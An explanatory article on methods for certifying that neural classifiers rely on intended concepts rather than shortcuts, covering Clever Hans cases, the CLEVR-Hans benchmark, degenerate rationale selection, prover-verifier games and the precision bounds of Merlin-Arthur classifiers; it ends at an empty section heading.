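# Verifying that neural classifiers rely on the intended concepts: certification methods and their limits

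## What would it mean to certify that a classifier relies on the intended concepts?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to "horse" or "car". A neural classifier uses a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that are tuned during training until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of new examples it labels correctly, but accuracy does not show which properties of the input led to those labels.

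Designers normally want a classifier's decisions to depend on particular human-understandable properties, called intended concepts. For example, a dermatologist wants a skin-cancer classifier to respond to the lesion. A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the available data but is not an intended concept. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes skin-cancer models that rely on skin markings or band-aids, and brain-disease models that rely on a participant's sex or recruitment site. A certificate is a checkable statement about what a model's decisions depend on, together with the assumptions behind it.

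### Clever Hans

The best-known case of reliance on a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Examiners discovered that he took his answers from the subtle facial expressions of the people asking, and failed when he could not see a face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) retells the story and equates "Clever Hans" behaviour in machine learning with reliance on a shortcut.

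Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with twenty object classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses hand-designed local image features into one long vector and draws a linear boundary between classes. The two scored almost the same on horses, with 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model on the benchmark's measure.

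The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each decision back to the pixels. This method passes the output score backwards through the computation and divides it among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. The resulting heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector model. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner, a small copyright watermark that nobody had noticed in years of work with the benchmark.

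A heatmap only suggests why a model made a prediction, so the team also tested the models on edited images. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car changed the Fisher vector model's prediction to "horse".

The famous classifier that read the tag was therefore not a neural network, a detail easily lost in retellings. The network did have a smaller flaw. It accepts only square images, so the team had padded oblong photographs by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes mostly produced plain blue strips. Inspecting heatmaps by hand did not reveal the problem, but a cluster analysis of the heatmaps found a group of aeroplane pictures in which the strips counted as evidence for an aeroplane. Padding with random noise instead lowered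 the aeroplane score, and adding strips of a suitable uniform colour raised it even for pictures without an aeroplane. The network relied only partly on the strips, since it still recognised most aeroplanes by the aeroplane itself.

Both classifiers are now obsolete, but the problem persists. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) describes shortcut learning as common, both in purely neural models and in models that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

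### Grey cubes

Nobody knows every regularity in ten thousand photographs, which makes photographs awkward material for testing a certificate. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, therefore built a data set with shortcuts of their own choosing. CLEVR-Hans consists of computer-rendered scenes whose objects vary in shape, size, colour, material and position, and the combination of objects in a scene determines its class. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

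- Class 1 scenes contain a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training and validation images the large cube is always grey. In the test images its colour varies at random.
- Class 2 scenes contain a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in training and validation, and either metal or rubber in the test images.
- Class 3 scenes contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere throughout, with no shortcut.

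Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. A larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts. Validation images share the shortcut with the training images, so a classifier that depends on grey cubes does well in validation but poorly on the test images.

Stammer and colleagues tried two designs. The first was a convolutional network (CNN), the standard kind of image network, which maps pixels directly to a class. The second starts with a concept extractor, which turns the image into a list of concept values giving each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. Another network then predicts the class from that list alone. This design is called a concept bottleneck model, and Turan and colleagues credit it to Koh and others in 2020. In symbols, the extractor g computes the concept encoding c = g(x) from the input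 x, and the class depends on x only through c.

The researchers also tried to correct each design during training. They gave masks marking the objects relevant to the class to the CNN, and the true class rules to the bottleneck model. The accuracies are mean percentages over five runs.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
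| CNN | 99.55 | 70.34 | 96.09 | 84.50 |
| CNN with object masks | 99.69 | 70.77 | 96.08 | 89.26 |
| Bottleneck model | 98.55 | 81.71 | 96.88 | 90.97 |
| Bottleneck model with class rules | 100.00 | 91.31 | 98.76 | 94.96 |

An ordinary image network can learn the CLEVR-Hans3 task when the data contains no shortcuts. Turan and colleagues trained one on a version without the shortcuts and measured 97.87% accuracy.

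The CNN's failure on CLEVR-Hans3 also shows why a heatmap cannot establish which concept a classifier relies on. A heatmap shows which place in the image matters, but not which property at that place, and a cube's grey color and its shape occupy the same pixels. With the masks, the CNN's heatmaps moved onto the right objects, but its test accuracy hardly changed (on CLEVR-Hans7, the masks improved accuracy by nearly five points).

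The bottleneck model makes this question answerable because colour and shape are separate entries in its list, but it does not prevent the problem. Its accuracy on the test images of class 1 was only 53%. When Stammer and colleagues penalised any use of the value "grey", accuracy rose to 83.5%, which is good evidence that relying on grey had lowered it, though both figures varied by eight or nine points between runs. The correction also required somebody who already knew about the grey cubes. Newer concept extractors have reduced the gap between validation and test accuracy but have not eliminated it. A bottleneck model that Turan and colleagues trained only on scenes with the shortcut reached 98.70% in validation and 95.04% on the test.

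### Entropy, mutual information and precision

To say how good a piece of evidence is, researchers borrow three quantities from information theory and statistics. Entropy measures uncertainty. If the classes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in bits. Two equally likely classes give 1 bit, and a class that is certain gives 0.

Mutual information is the reduction in one variable's entropy that comes from learning another. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) applies it to features, meaning parts of an input. It takes the entropy of the class over all inputs and subtracts the entropy of the class among inputs that contain the feature. The textbook quantity averages over inputs with and without the feature, while this version considers only inputs with it. The precision of a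 feature in a given input is the probability that another input containing the feature has the same class.

Suppose a collection holds 100 scenes of class 1 and 100 scenes of other classes. These numbers are invented for the arithmetic. Every class 1 scene contains a large grey cube, and so do 25 of the others. The precision of "large grey cube" for class 1 is then 100/125 = 0.8. Before anyone looks, the entropy is 1 bit. Among the 125 scenes with a large grey cube it is

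−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits,

so the feature supplies about 0.28 bits. Now repaint the cubes at random, so that 25 class 1 scenes and 25 others contain a large grey one. Precision drops to 0.5 and the information to zero.

Much of the information is gained as precision rises from 0.8 to 1. It is 0.71 bits at a precision of 0.95 and 0.92 bits at 0.99. Because entropy falls steeply just before precision reaches 1, Wäldchen and colleagues prefer to state their results in terms of precision. They also average precision over the features that a selection procedure picks for different inputs. With two classes, the average information is at least the entropy of the class minus the binary entropy of the average precision, so a lower bound on average precision gives a lower bound on average information.

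Stammer and colleagues generated the scenes so that no image contains the complete rule of another class. A large cube together with a large cylinder therefore has a precision of 1 for class 1. So does a large *grey* cube together with a large cylinder, and in the training data the two features occur in exactly the same images, so no statistic computed from those images and their labels can distinguish them. On the test images, the grey version still has a precision of 1 because every scene that contains it belongs to class 1, but most class 1 scenes no longer contain it. High precision means that the evidence suffices where it is present, so a classifier that relies on it can still miss most of the class.

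A single large grey cube, however, may appear in any class. Stammer and colleagues suspect that this is why the classes shared by the two versions were, surprisingly, easier for every model in CLEVR-Hans7. With more classes, there are more scenes in which a large grey cube appears under a different label, so grey is a weaker shortcut.

### Four claims about a concept

All the quantities above describe data. None of them involves a classifier, and yet "the network uses the concept" is a phrase that people attach to evidence of very different kinds. At least four claims hide behind it:

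1. Readability: an observer can recover the concept from the network's internal activations.
2. Informativeness: knowing the concept reduces uncertainty about the label.
3. Reliance: the decision changes when the concept changes and everything else stays the same.
4. Naming: the unit that bears the concept's name detects that concept.

If a network is trained on scenes with cubes of every colour, its early layers will probably encode colour, and an observer could read "grey" from them even if the class never depends on it. Rane and colleagues measured this difference between encoding a concept and relying on it in skin-cancer classifiers. They pasted a microscope-lens artefact into melanoma images, trained some models with it and one without, and then audited the clean model on image collections in which the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. A linear probe, a simple classifier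 that tries to predict a concept from activations, assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance among eighteen candidate concepts. But the clean model was trained without the artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on it. The early layers of all the models encoded the artefact, but it persisted up to the output only in the models trained with it.

A network can also rely on a concept that a probe fails to read. For example, it may encode "grey" in a nonlinear way that a linear probe misses, and still change its answer when somebody repaints the cube. Rane and colleagues concede that linear methods, including their own, can fail in this way.

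In CLEVR-Hans3, how informative a feature is about the class does not determine whether a classifier relies on it. In the training data, the metal of the small sphere accompanies class 2 as consistently as grey accompanies class 1. Stammer and colleagues found that the CNN had trouble when the cubes changed colour but no apparent difficulty when the sphere changed material. Similarly, two classifiers faced the same correlation with the source tags, and only one depended on it. A network that learned the grey shortcut fails on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images because it still relies on grey, which carries almost no information about the class there.

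A classifier can also rely on a concept that has the wrong name. Suppose a bottleneck model has a unit called "large cube" that was trained only on grey examples. The unit may respond to large grey things, in which case it would not respond to a large red cube. Yet the class rule, "large cube and large cylinder", would read exactly as the designers intended, and switching the unit off would change the decision. In the bottleneck model of Stammer and colleagues, the concept names were largely accurate because the extractor had been trained with correct labels on the original CLEVR scenes, but the class decision still relied on "grey". Misnaming is more likely when extractors discover concepts with little supervision. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts can differ from what experts mean by them even when the classifier performs well.

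Reliance is the closest of the four to what designers want to know, and the hardest to establish from observation. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted horse photographs by whether they showed a tournament hurdle, and found that both a neural network and a Fisher vector model did better on the pictures with hurdles. But a horse at a hurdle is usually in mid-jump and photographed from the front, so either the hurdle or the pose could explain the difference. Heatmaps suggested that the network responded to the horse in this pose, and that only the Fisher vector model used the hurdle. A renderer can repaint a cube without changing the rest of the scene, but photographs rarely allow such an isolated change.

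Passing one test of reliance is not enough. A network that looks for a large grey cube will change its answer when a sphere replaces the cube, so it passes a test for dependence on shape even though it also depends on colour. Certifying that a classifier relies on the *intended* concepts requires showing that its decision depends on them and not on shortcuts, including shortcuts nobody has thought to name.

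### What a certificate consists of

Any certificate consists of a claim, a measurable quantity, the assumptions that link the quantity to the claim, and a party who checks it. CLEVR-Hans provides a crude example, in which the claim is that the classifier does not depend on the colour of the cube and the quantity is the gap between validation and test accuracy. The inference assumes that the test images remove the correlation between colour and class, that they differ in no other relevant way, and that 750 images per class are enough to expose a dependence. Whoever holds the test images can check the claim, but the gap is no longer good evidence if the developer has trained on those images.

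The assumptions deserve as much attention as the measurement, since a small gap or a low error rate looks the same whether or not they hold. Some assumptions cannot be checked at all. For example, Turan and colleagues say that two of the conditions behind their guarantee cannot in general be estimated from data.

Existing methods fall into three families. In a prover–verifier game, a prover selects part of the input as evidence, and a verifier decides the class from that evidence alone. Under further assumptions, the verifier's error rates can give a lower bound on how informative the evidence is. Statistical and intervention tests use a trained network's activations, or its response to edits, to check whether a concept affects the decision. Formal verification uses the network's equations to prove that a statement about its decisions holds for every input in a stated range. Wäldchen and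 colleagues warn that the computation this requires can grow exponentially for neural networks.

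## Why is accuracy on the selected features not enough?

One way to find out what a classifier relies on is to show it only a small part of each input. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) does this for text with a select-then-predict classifier, which consists of two neural networks. A selector reads a whole review and picks a few words, and a predictor then estimates the reviewer's rating from those words alone.

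The training data contains ratings but no hints about which words matter. Let zₜ be 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the average of

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The λ₁ term penalises each selected word. The λ₂ term penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

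Lei and colleagues tested the design on about 1.5 million beer reviews, whose writers rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For about a thousand reviews, annotators marked which aspect each sentence covered. When the system predicted the appearance rating, 96% of its selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model, which learns a weight for each word, and 38% for an older linear classifier.

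Good accuracy does not show that the selected words are informative, even though the predictor receives nothing else. The selector processes the whole review, and its choice of words can itself reveal the label.

### Boats and islands

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of boats and islands, in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Suppose there are 100 pictures of each class and every picture shows both sea and sky (the numbers are invented). The precision of "sea" is then 100/200 = 0.5, and it provides zero bits of information about the class.

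Suppose the selector sends the predictor a patch of sea from every boat picture and a patch of sky from every island picture. The predictor learns to label sea as "boat" and sky as "island". Its accuracy is 100%, although neither feature is informative.

Accuracy depends on the pictures from which the selector sends a feature, while precision depends on all the pictures that contain it. Half of the pictures that contain sea show boats, but the selector sends sea only from pictures that show boats. Testing on new pictures does not expose this arrangement, because the selector treats them the same way.

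### Degenerate selections in beer reviews

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) found this failure in text classifiers and called it degeneration. In the paper's simplest example, the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one.

To look for a real case, they trained a model with Lei and colleagues' design on the parts of beer reviews that discuss appearance. It tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these passages begin with a colour, and the researchers suggest that the model's two networks used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The problem was partly visible in the model's accuracy on held-out reviews, which was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text.

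Accuracy on the selected features did not reveal the problem in the main experiment, where the selector first guessed the label from the full text and then chose words based on that guess. The experiment used reviews covering several aspects, and the selector kept 10% of the words. A classifier that read the full text reached 87.59% accuracy.

| Design | Accuracy (%) | Selected words that annotators had also marked (%) |
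|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.70 | 17.75 |
| Lei and colleagues | 82.05 | 86.14 |
| The same, with a third player | 83.45 | 86.54 |
| Selector that guesses the label first | 87.10 | 68.37 |
| The same, with a third player | 86.16 | 85.67 |

The most accurate design had the worst selections of the four trained ones. Annotators can overlook a clue, so a mismatch with their markings does not prove that the selected words are uninformative. A further test on the appearance passages gives stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues removed the words chosen by the label-guessing selector and trained another classifier on the rest. It reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% when they removed random words, so removing the chosen words hurt prediction less.

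The third player in the table makes this test part of the training. It is trained to predict the label from the unselected words, while the selector is trained to prevent this. With images, a selector that sends only the sea then does badly, because the third player can still predict the label from the boat. Adding the third player lowered the label-guessing selector's accuracy by about one point and restored most of its match with the annotators. However, it does not guarantee that the selected features are informative. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a data set in which uninformative features pass this test on almost every image.

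Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that selection can create a misleading correlation even when the original data contains none. They describe a feedback loop in which the selector happens to pick a meaningless pattern slightly more often from one class, the predictor learns to use it, and training then rewards the selector for picking it again.

In one experiment, a selector was trained only to pick about 10% of the text, with no reward for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these essentially random snippets reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same snippets, so they contained little sentiment. But the first predictor did poorly on validation data, which suggests that it had largely memorised its training examples. The experiment therefore shows only that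 high training accuracy is poor evidence that the selected text is informative, while the boat example supports a stronger conclusion.

On hotel reviews, the design of Lei and colleagues predicted service ratings with 97.5% accuracy, but its selections scored only 33.5 out of 100 for overlap with human annotations. After Liu and colleagues added an adversary, accuracy barely changed, at 97.0%, while overlap rose to 47.1. Anyone choosing between the two systems by accuracy would have picked the first, even though its selections matched the human annotations less closely.

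### How an adversary breaks the agreement

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, had already proposed an adversarial selector. The Merlin–Arthur classifier of Wäldchen and colleagues has such an adversary too, and also allows the predictor to abstain. Arthur is the predictor, Merlin selects features to help him name the right class, and Morgana selects features to make him name the wrong one. Arthur does not know who sent a feature. With the 200 pictures from before, the agreement breaks down as follows:

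1. Merlin sends sea for boats and sky for islands, and Arthur answers accordingly. Completeness, the share of Merlin's features on which Arthur names the right class, is 100%.
2. Morgana sends the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur answers "island". She can do the same with the sea from an island picture. Every picture contains both features, so soundness, the share of Morgana's features on which Arthur avoids a wrong class, is zero.
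3. Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Abstaining counts as success against Morgana, so soundness rises to 100%. But he also abstains when Merlin sends these features, and completeness falls to zero.
4. Merlin has to find something else. He sends the hull of the boat or the island's beach, which Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class. Arthur can safely name a class again, and both measures are high.

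Arthur must be able to abstain for this process to work. If he had to name a class for every feature, he would have to assign the sky to either boats or islands. Morgana could then fool him on every picture of the other class by sending him the sky.

In another design, Liu and colleagues train an attacker to select words that lead the predictor to the wrong label, then train the predictor to give both labels equal probability on those words. On beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often before this second step was added, and about 50% of the time afterward, no better than chance. Adding the attacker to the original design also improved the overlap with human annotations in all nine beer settings that tested this change, by up to nine points, though each text result comes from a single random seed.

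The adversary removes only correlations that feature selection creates. In the CLEVR-Hans3 training scenes, the combination of a large grey cube and a large cylinder occurs only in class 1, so Morgana can never send it from a scene in another class, and the game does not penalize the shortcut. Invariant rationalization, a later method, is meant to address correlations already present in the data.

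### What Chang and colleagues proved

Chang and colleagues use three players for each class. For the positive class, a cooperative selector picks words from positive reviews and an adversarial selector picks words from negative ones. Both are trained to make a discriminator classify their words as coming from a positive review.

The proof treats a review as a set of words. Suppose the cooperative selector picks word i in a fraction fᵢ of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a fraction qᵢ of negative reviews. The adversary's best response is to pick it in a fraction

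min(fᵢ, qᵢ)

of negative reviews. In other words, the adversary copies the cooperative selector as far as the negative reviews allow.

Suppose that commas occur in 90% of both positive and negative reviews, while "delicious" occurs in 30% of positive and 5% of negative ones (again, invented numbers). The adversary can select commas exactly as often as the other selector does, so the discriminator learns nothing from a selected comma. But the adversary can pick "delicious" in at most 5% of negative reviews. If the classes are equally common and both selectors pick the word whenever they can, a review from which it was picked is positive with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86, which is also the word's precision.

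The cooperative selector therefore gains only from words that are more common in its own class, so punctuation codes are no longer a good strategy. Chang and colleagues show that, under some further technical assumptions, the selector's best choice within a length limit maximises the part of the mutual information that concerns this class.

Wäldchen and colleagues point out three restrictions on this result:

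- **Independent features.** The proof assumes that, within a class, the presence of one word does not affect the probability of another. This is unrealistic for text and images. If it were true, researchers could simply model the data distribution directly.
- **One feature at a time.** The selectors consider each word without its context. But "bad" means something different in "not bad", and Chang and colleagues warned their human evaluators about exactly this kind of trick. They dropped the restriction in their experiments, where the selector reads the whole text.
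- **No numbers.** The theorem describes the best possible selector. It does not say how informative the features of an imperfect trained selector must be.

The experimental results were also mixed. Human evaluators saw only the selected words and had to guess the aspect and sentiment of a beer review. For palate, they were right 68% of the time with the new method and 50% with the design of Lei and colleagues. For aroma, the new method did worse, at 42% against 57%. Chang and colleagues suggest this was because the aroma passages often contain mixed opinions, which their method separates by class.

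### Interactive proofs

The names Merlin and Arthur come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that the answer to a question is "yes". The proof system is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes". It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is "no".

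For example, suppose a verifier wants to know whether some of the numbers 7, 18, 25, 31 and 46 add up to 64. Finding the right numbers in a long list can require an enormous search, but if a prover names 18 and 46, the verifier only has to add them. If no combination adds up to 64, the prover can't send one that passes this check.

The analogy with classifiers is limited. The verifier in the example follows a fixed procedure, and simple arithmetic shows that it is sound against every prover. Arthur is a trained network with no such proof. Its soundness is an error rate measured against a particular Morgana on a particular set of inputs, and a stronger adversary might still fool it. Arthur also sees only the selected features, whereas a verifier in complexity theory is given the whole question.

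*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) adapts the formal definitions to learned players. It restricts the prover and verifier to given sets of strategies, lets them exchange a sequence of messages, and allows a small probability of error. It also separates two properties that are useful for comparing protocols. Validity, which covers completeness and soundness, depends on the verifier. Zero knowledge, which depends on the prover, means that the verifier learns only whether the answer is "yes". A certificate about intended concepts needs almost the opposite of zero knowledge, because people must be able to see from the selected features what the decision is based on.

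### When does training lead to an honest protocol?

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked when training two networks against each other produces a complete and sound protocol. The verifier is trained to answer correctly, while a single prover always argues for "yes". The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and works against it when the correct answer is "no".

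They compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn the question. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating, given the order of play. The order matters a great deal:

- If the verifier knows the question before choosing its strategy, it can adopt a rule that always gives the right answer to that one question, and it never learns to check anything.
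- If the prover commits first and the question comes last, the prover does best by sending messages that contain no information.
- If both choose at the same time, before seeing the question, every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium. But so is the case where the verifier ignores the prover.
- If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

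Anil and colleagues nevertheless trained both players in the simultaneous version, because finding the verifier-first equilibrium often takes too much computation. They warn against judging the verifier by its accuracy during training, since it may have learned to recognise a pattern in the prover's behaviour that happens to correlate with the answer. They tested the verifier by freezing it, then either training the prover further or directly optimising the messages to fool it.

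In one task, each image was a grid of ten by ten red and blue squares containing a plus sign, and the colour of the plus determined the class. The verifier could examine only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After freezing, verifiers from both the adversarial game and purely cooperative training accepted every true case. The difference appeared when the right answer was "no". The cooperatively trained verifier scored 0.0 against both attacks, while the one from the game scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. (The tables call this score precision, but the captions call it specificity, the share of false cases the verifier rejects. Only specificity fits, because a verifier that accepts every true case cannot have a precision of zero.)

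These are small artificial tasks in which a perfect check exists. The theory also assumes that the input fully determines the label and that some available verifier is both complete and sound. Anil and colleagues note that the behaviour of players near an equilibrium, but not at one, needs more study. Wäldchen and colleagues object that many classification problems have no perfect strategy when the selected features must be small. For example, a few pixels of a handwritten digit may fit two different digits. Their Merlin–Arthur theorems therefore use measured completeness and soundness, both of which may be below 100%.

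## What does the Merlin–Arthur classifier guarantee?

Wäldchen and colleagues (2022, final version 2024) prove that two measurable error rates, one for completeness and one for soundness, set a lower limit on the average precision of Merlin's features. If the data and Morgana meet certain conditions, Merlin's features are informative on average when Arthur usually names the right class from what Merlin sends and Morgana rarely finds anything that makes him name the wrong one. Newer systems still rely on this work, including the Neural Concept Verifier of Turan and colleagues (2026).

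The Merlin–Arthur classifier uses a game because precision is hard to measure directly. Measuring it requires several inputs that contain the same feature, but in a collection of photographs, any patch large enough to indicate the class probably occurs only once. Researchers could keep the patch and have a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, fill in the rest of the picture many times, but a model trained on the same photographs as the classifier learns the same correlations. Given a horse from the PASCAL photographs, it would put the source tag back in the corner, and a classifier that relies only on the tag would seem to recognise horses.

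### The players and their errors

The theory covers two classes, numbered −1 and 1, and assumes that every input x has exactly one true class c(x). An input is a list of numbers, such as pixel values. A feature z is any selection of these numbers together with their positions, so a dark pixel in the centre is a different feature from a dark pixel in the corner. We write z ⊆ x when x contains z.

- Merlin (M) and Morgana (M̂) are feature selectors. Each takes a whole input and returns a feature that the input contains, so M(x) ⊆ x.
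- Arthur (A) is a feature classifier. He takes a feature and returns −1, 1 or 0, where 0 means "don't know".

The error set E contains every input on which Arthur fails in either role:

A(M(x)) ≠ c(x) or A(M̂(x)) = −c(x).

Abstaining therefore counts as a failure only on Merlin's features.

The completeness error ε_c is 1 minus completeness, and the soundness error ε_s is 1 minus soundness. In the theory, each error is the larger of its values on the two classes, so a good result on one class cannot offset a bad result on the other.

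The average precision of Merlin's features is

Pr(M) = E_y [ P_x ( c(x) = c(y) | M(y) ⊆ x ) ].

The inner probability is the precision of the feature that Merlin selects from y, and the outer average runs over all inputs y.

Arthur has to judge each feature alone. Wäldchen and colleagues show why by comparing their game with debate, where the verifier sees what both provers have sent before he decides. In their counterexample, one class contains the number pairs [1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6] and so on, and the other contains [3, 2], [5, 4], [7, 6] and so on. Apart from the ends of the list, every number occurs once in each class, so a single number gives no information about the class. Merlin always sends the smaller number of the pair, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum that fits everything he has received. From [3, 4] Merlin sends the 3, which fits both [3, 4] and [3, 2], and Arthur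 correctly picks [3, 4]. Morgana cannot mislead him, because she can only add the other number, which identifies the pair. Debate therefore reaches perfect scores on this data with uninformative features. When Arthur has to judge each feature alone, the best he and Merlin can achieve is an error rate of one third for both completeness and soundness.

### Perfect precision on most of the data

The first theorem concerns players at their best. For a given Merlin, let ε_M be the share of inputs in the error set when Morgana always makes her best reply and Arthur uses the rule that limits the damage most:

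ε_M = min over A, max over M̂, of P(x ∈ E).

By the theorem, there is a subset D′ that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε_M of the data, and Merlin's features have an average precision of 1 on D′. Within D′, a feature Merlin selects completely determines the class.

Take the 100 boat pictures and 100 island pictures again, and treat all hulls as one feature and all beaches as another. Merlin sends the hull from boat pictures and the beach from island pictures. Suppose four boat pictures also show a beach and two island pictures also show a hull. Arthur's best rule is to answer "boat" to a hull and "island" to a beach, and Morgana can fool him only on those six pictures. So ε_M is 6/200, or 3%. In the other 194, hulls appear only in boat pictures and beaches only in island pictures.

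The proof is short:

1. Fix Arthur's best rule and Morgana's best reply to it, and remove every input in the error set. What remains is D′.
2. Suppose that D′ still contains two inputs y and x of different classes, and that x contains the feature M(y).
3. Arthur answers c(y) when he receives M(y), because otherwise y would have been in the error set.
4. Morgana could send the same feature from x. Arthur would again answer c(y), which is wrong for x. So x was in the error set and cannot be in D′, a contradiction.

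The argument holds for any strategy Merlin follows. It also doesn't require Arthur's rule to be the best one, so it applies to a trained Arthur if his own failure rate replaces ε_M. But it does require Morgana to find every opportunity to fool Arthur, and a trained adversary can miss some.

The restriction to D′ matters because average precision on the full data can be lower than 1 − ε_M. In the boat example, the features are also good on the full data, with precisions of 100/102 for the hull and 100/104 for the beach. But Wäldchen and colleagues construct a set of 14 images in which ε_M is only 1/7, yet each feature that Merlin relies on occurs equally often in both classes and so has a precision of 0.5. This happens because two of the images each contain, all at once, features that are spread over six images in the other class. Without those two images, each feature would have a precision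 of 1.

### From error rates to average precision

The second theorem applies to the full data and to imperfect players. It needs three further numbers. B is the class imbalance, the frequency of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one. The asymmetric feature correlation κ measures how much more a set of features is bunched into few inputs of one class than of the other, as in the 14 images. The relative success rate α measures how well Morgana finds convincing features, compared with Merlin, on inputs that contain one. The bound is then

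Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs of each class, ε_c is 0.05, ε_s is 0.01, and Morgana finds a misleading feature whenever one exists, so α = 1.

1. Arthur names the right class for at least 950 inputs of class 1. Collect the features that Merlin sent for these inputs in a set F. At least 950 inputs of class 1 then contain a member of F.
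2. If an input of class −1 contains a member of F, Morgana can send it, and Arthur will answer "class 1". She succeeds on at most 10 inputs, so at most 10 inputs of class −1 contain a member of F.
3. Among all the inputs that contain some member of F, at least 950 in 960 therefore belong to class 1, or 99.0%.
4. That figure describes the set F as a whole, while precision concerns each feature separately. The factor κ covers the difference. If κ is 10, the 10 inputs of class −1 count as 100, and the share drops to 950 in 1,050, or 90.5%.
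5. Nothing is known about the features that Merlin sent for the remaining 5% of inputs, where Arthur failed. The proof assumes the worst, a precision of zero, and subtracts 0.05.

The same argument applies to class −1. With κ = 1 the result is 0.94, and with κ = 10 it is 0.85.

The corresponding lower limit on the average information is H(c) − H_b(Pr(M)), the entropy of the class minus the binary entropy of the average precision. With two equally common classes, H(c) is 1 bit, and the error rates above give:

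| κ | Average precision, at least | Information, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 100 | 0.44 | no guarantee |

The lower limit of 0.44 in the last row is uninformative because a Merlin who sends nothing reaches a higher average precision, 0.5.

The same 5% and 1% error rates can thus give a useful guarantee or none, depending on κ. The formula uses κ, α and ε_s only in the product κε_s/α, so a tenfold increase in κ lowers the guaranteed precision as much as a tenfold weaker Morgana does, and a tenfold lower soundness error offsets either. With κ = 100, for example, a soundness error of 0.001 restores the guaranteed precision to 0.85.

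Wäldchen and colleagues multiply κ by α in the bound on their conference poster, but the proof in their paper divides by α. Division must be correct, because multiplying by α would make the guarantee stronger when Morgana is weaker.

Better soundness cannot make up for poor completeness. Even if Morgana never succeeds, the bound on precision cannot exceed 1 − ε_c. A completeness error of 5% therefore limits the guaranteed information to at most 0.71 bits, and guaranteeing 0.92 bits requires an error of 1% or less.

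Class imbalance weakens the guarantee mainly because there is less to learn about the class. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to one class, so B = 9 and the entropy of the class is only 0.47 bits. With κ = 10 and the same error rates, the formula still gives a precision of about 0.85. But a Merlin who sends nothing would reach 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the bound on information falls below zero. Even with κ = 1, the bound is only 0.14 bits. A precision figure can therefore be misleading when it is reported without the class frequencies.

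### From the average to a single feature

An auditor looking at one decision wants to know whether the feature behind that decision is informative. The average does not settle this, but it does limit how many features can be bad. Wäldchen and colleagues use Markov's inequality, the elementary fact that a quantity that is never negative cannot often be much larger than its average. For any threshold δ, the probability that Merlin selects a feature with a precision of at least 1 − δ is at least

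1 − (1 − Pr(M))/δ.

If the average precision is 0.94, features fall short of 1 by 0.06 on average. If more than 30% of inputs yielded features that fell short by 0.2 or more, the average shortfall would exceed 0.06, so at least 70% of inputs must yield a feature with a precision of 0.8 or better. By the same reasoning, at least 88% yield one with a precision of 0.5 or better, but only 40% are guaranteed to yield one with a precision of 0.9 or better.

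These figures fall quickly as the average falls. At an average of 0.85, a precision of 0.8 or better is guaranteed for only 25% of inputs. The true share may be much higher, since the bound has to hold even for the worst distribution with that average. But the lemma does not identify which features are good. It supports a statement about the system, such as "most of its evidence is informative", but a person affected by a particular decision learns only how likely it is that the evidence in their case was informative.

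### Training the three players

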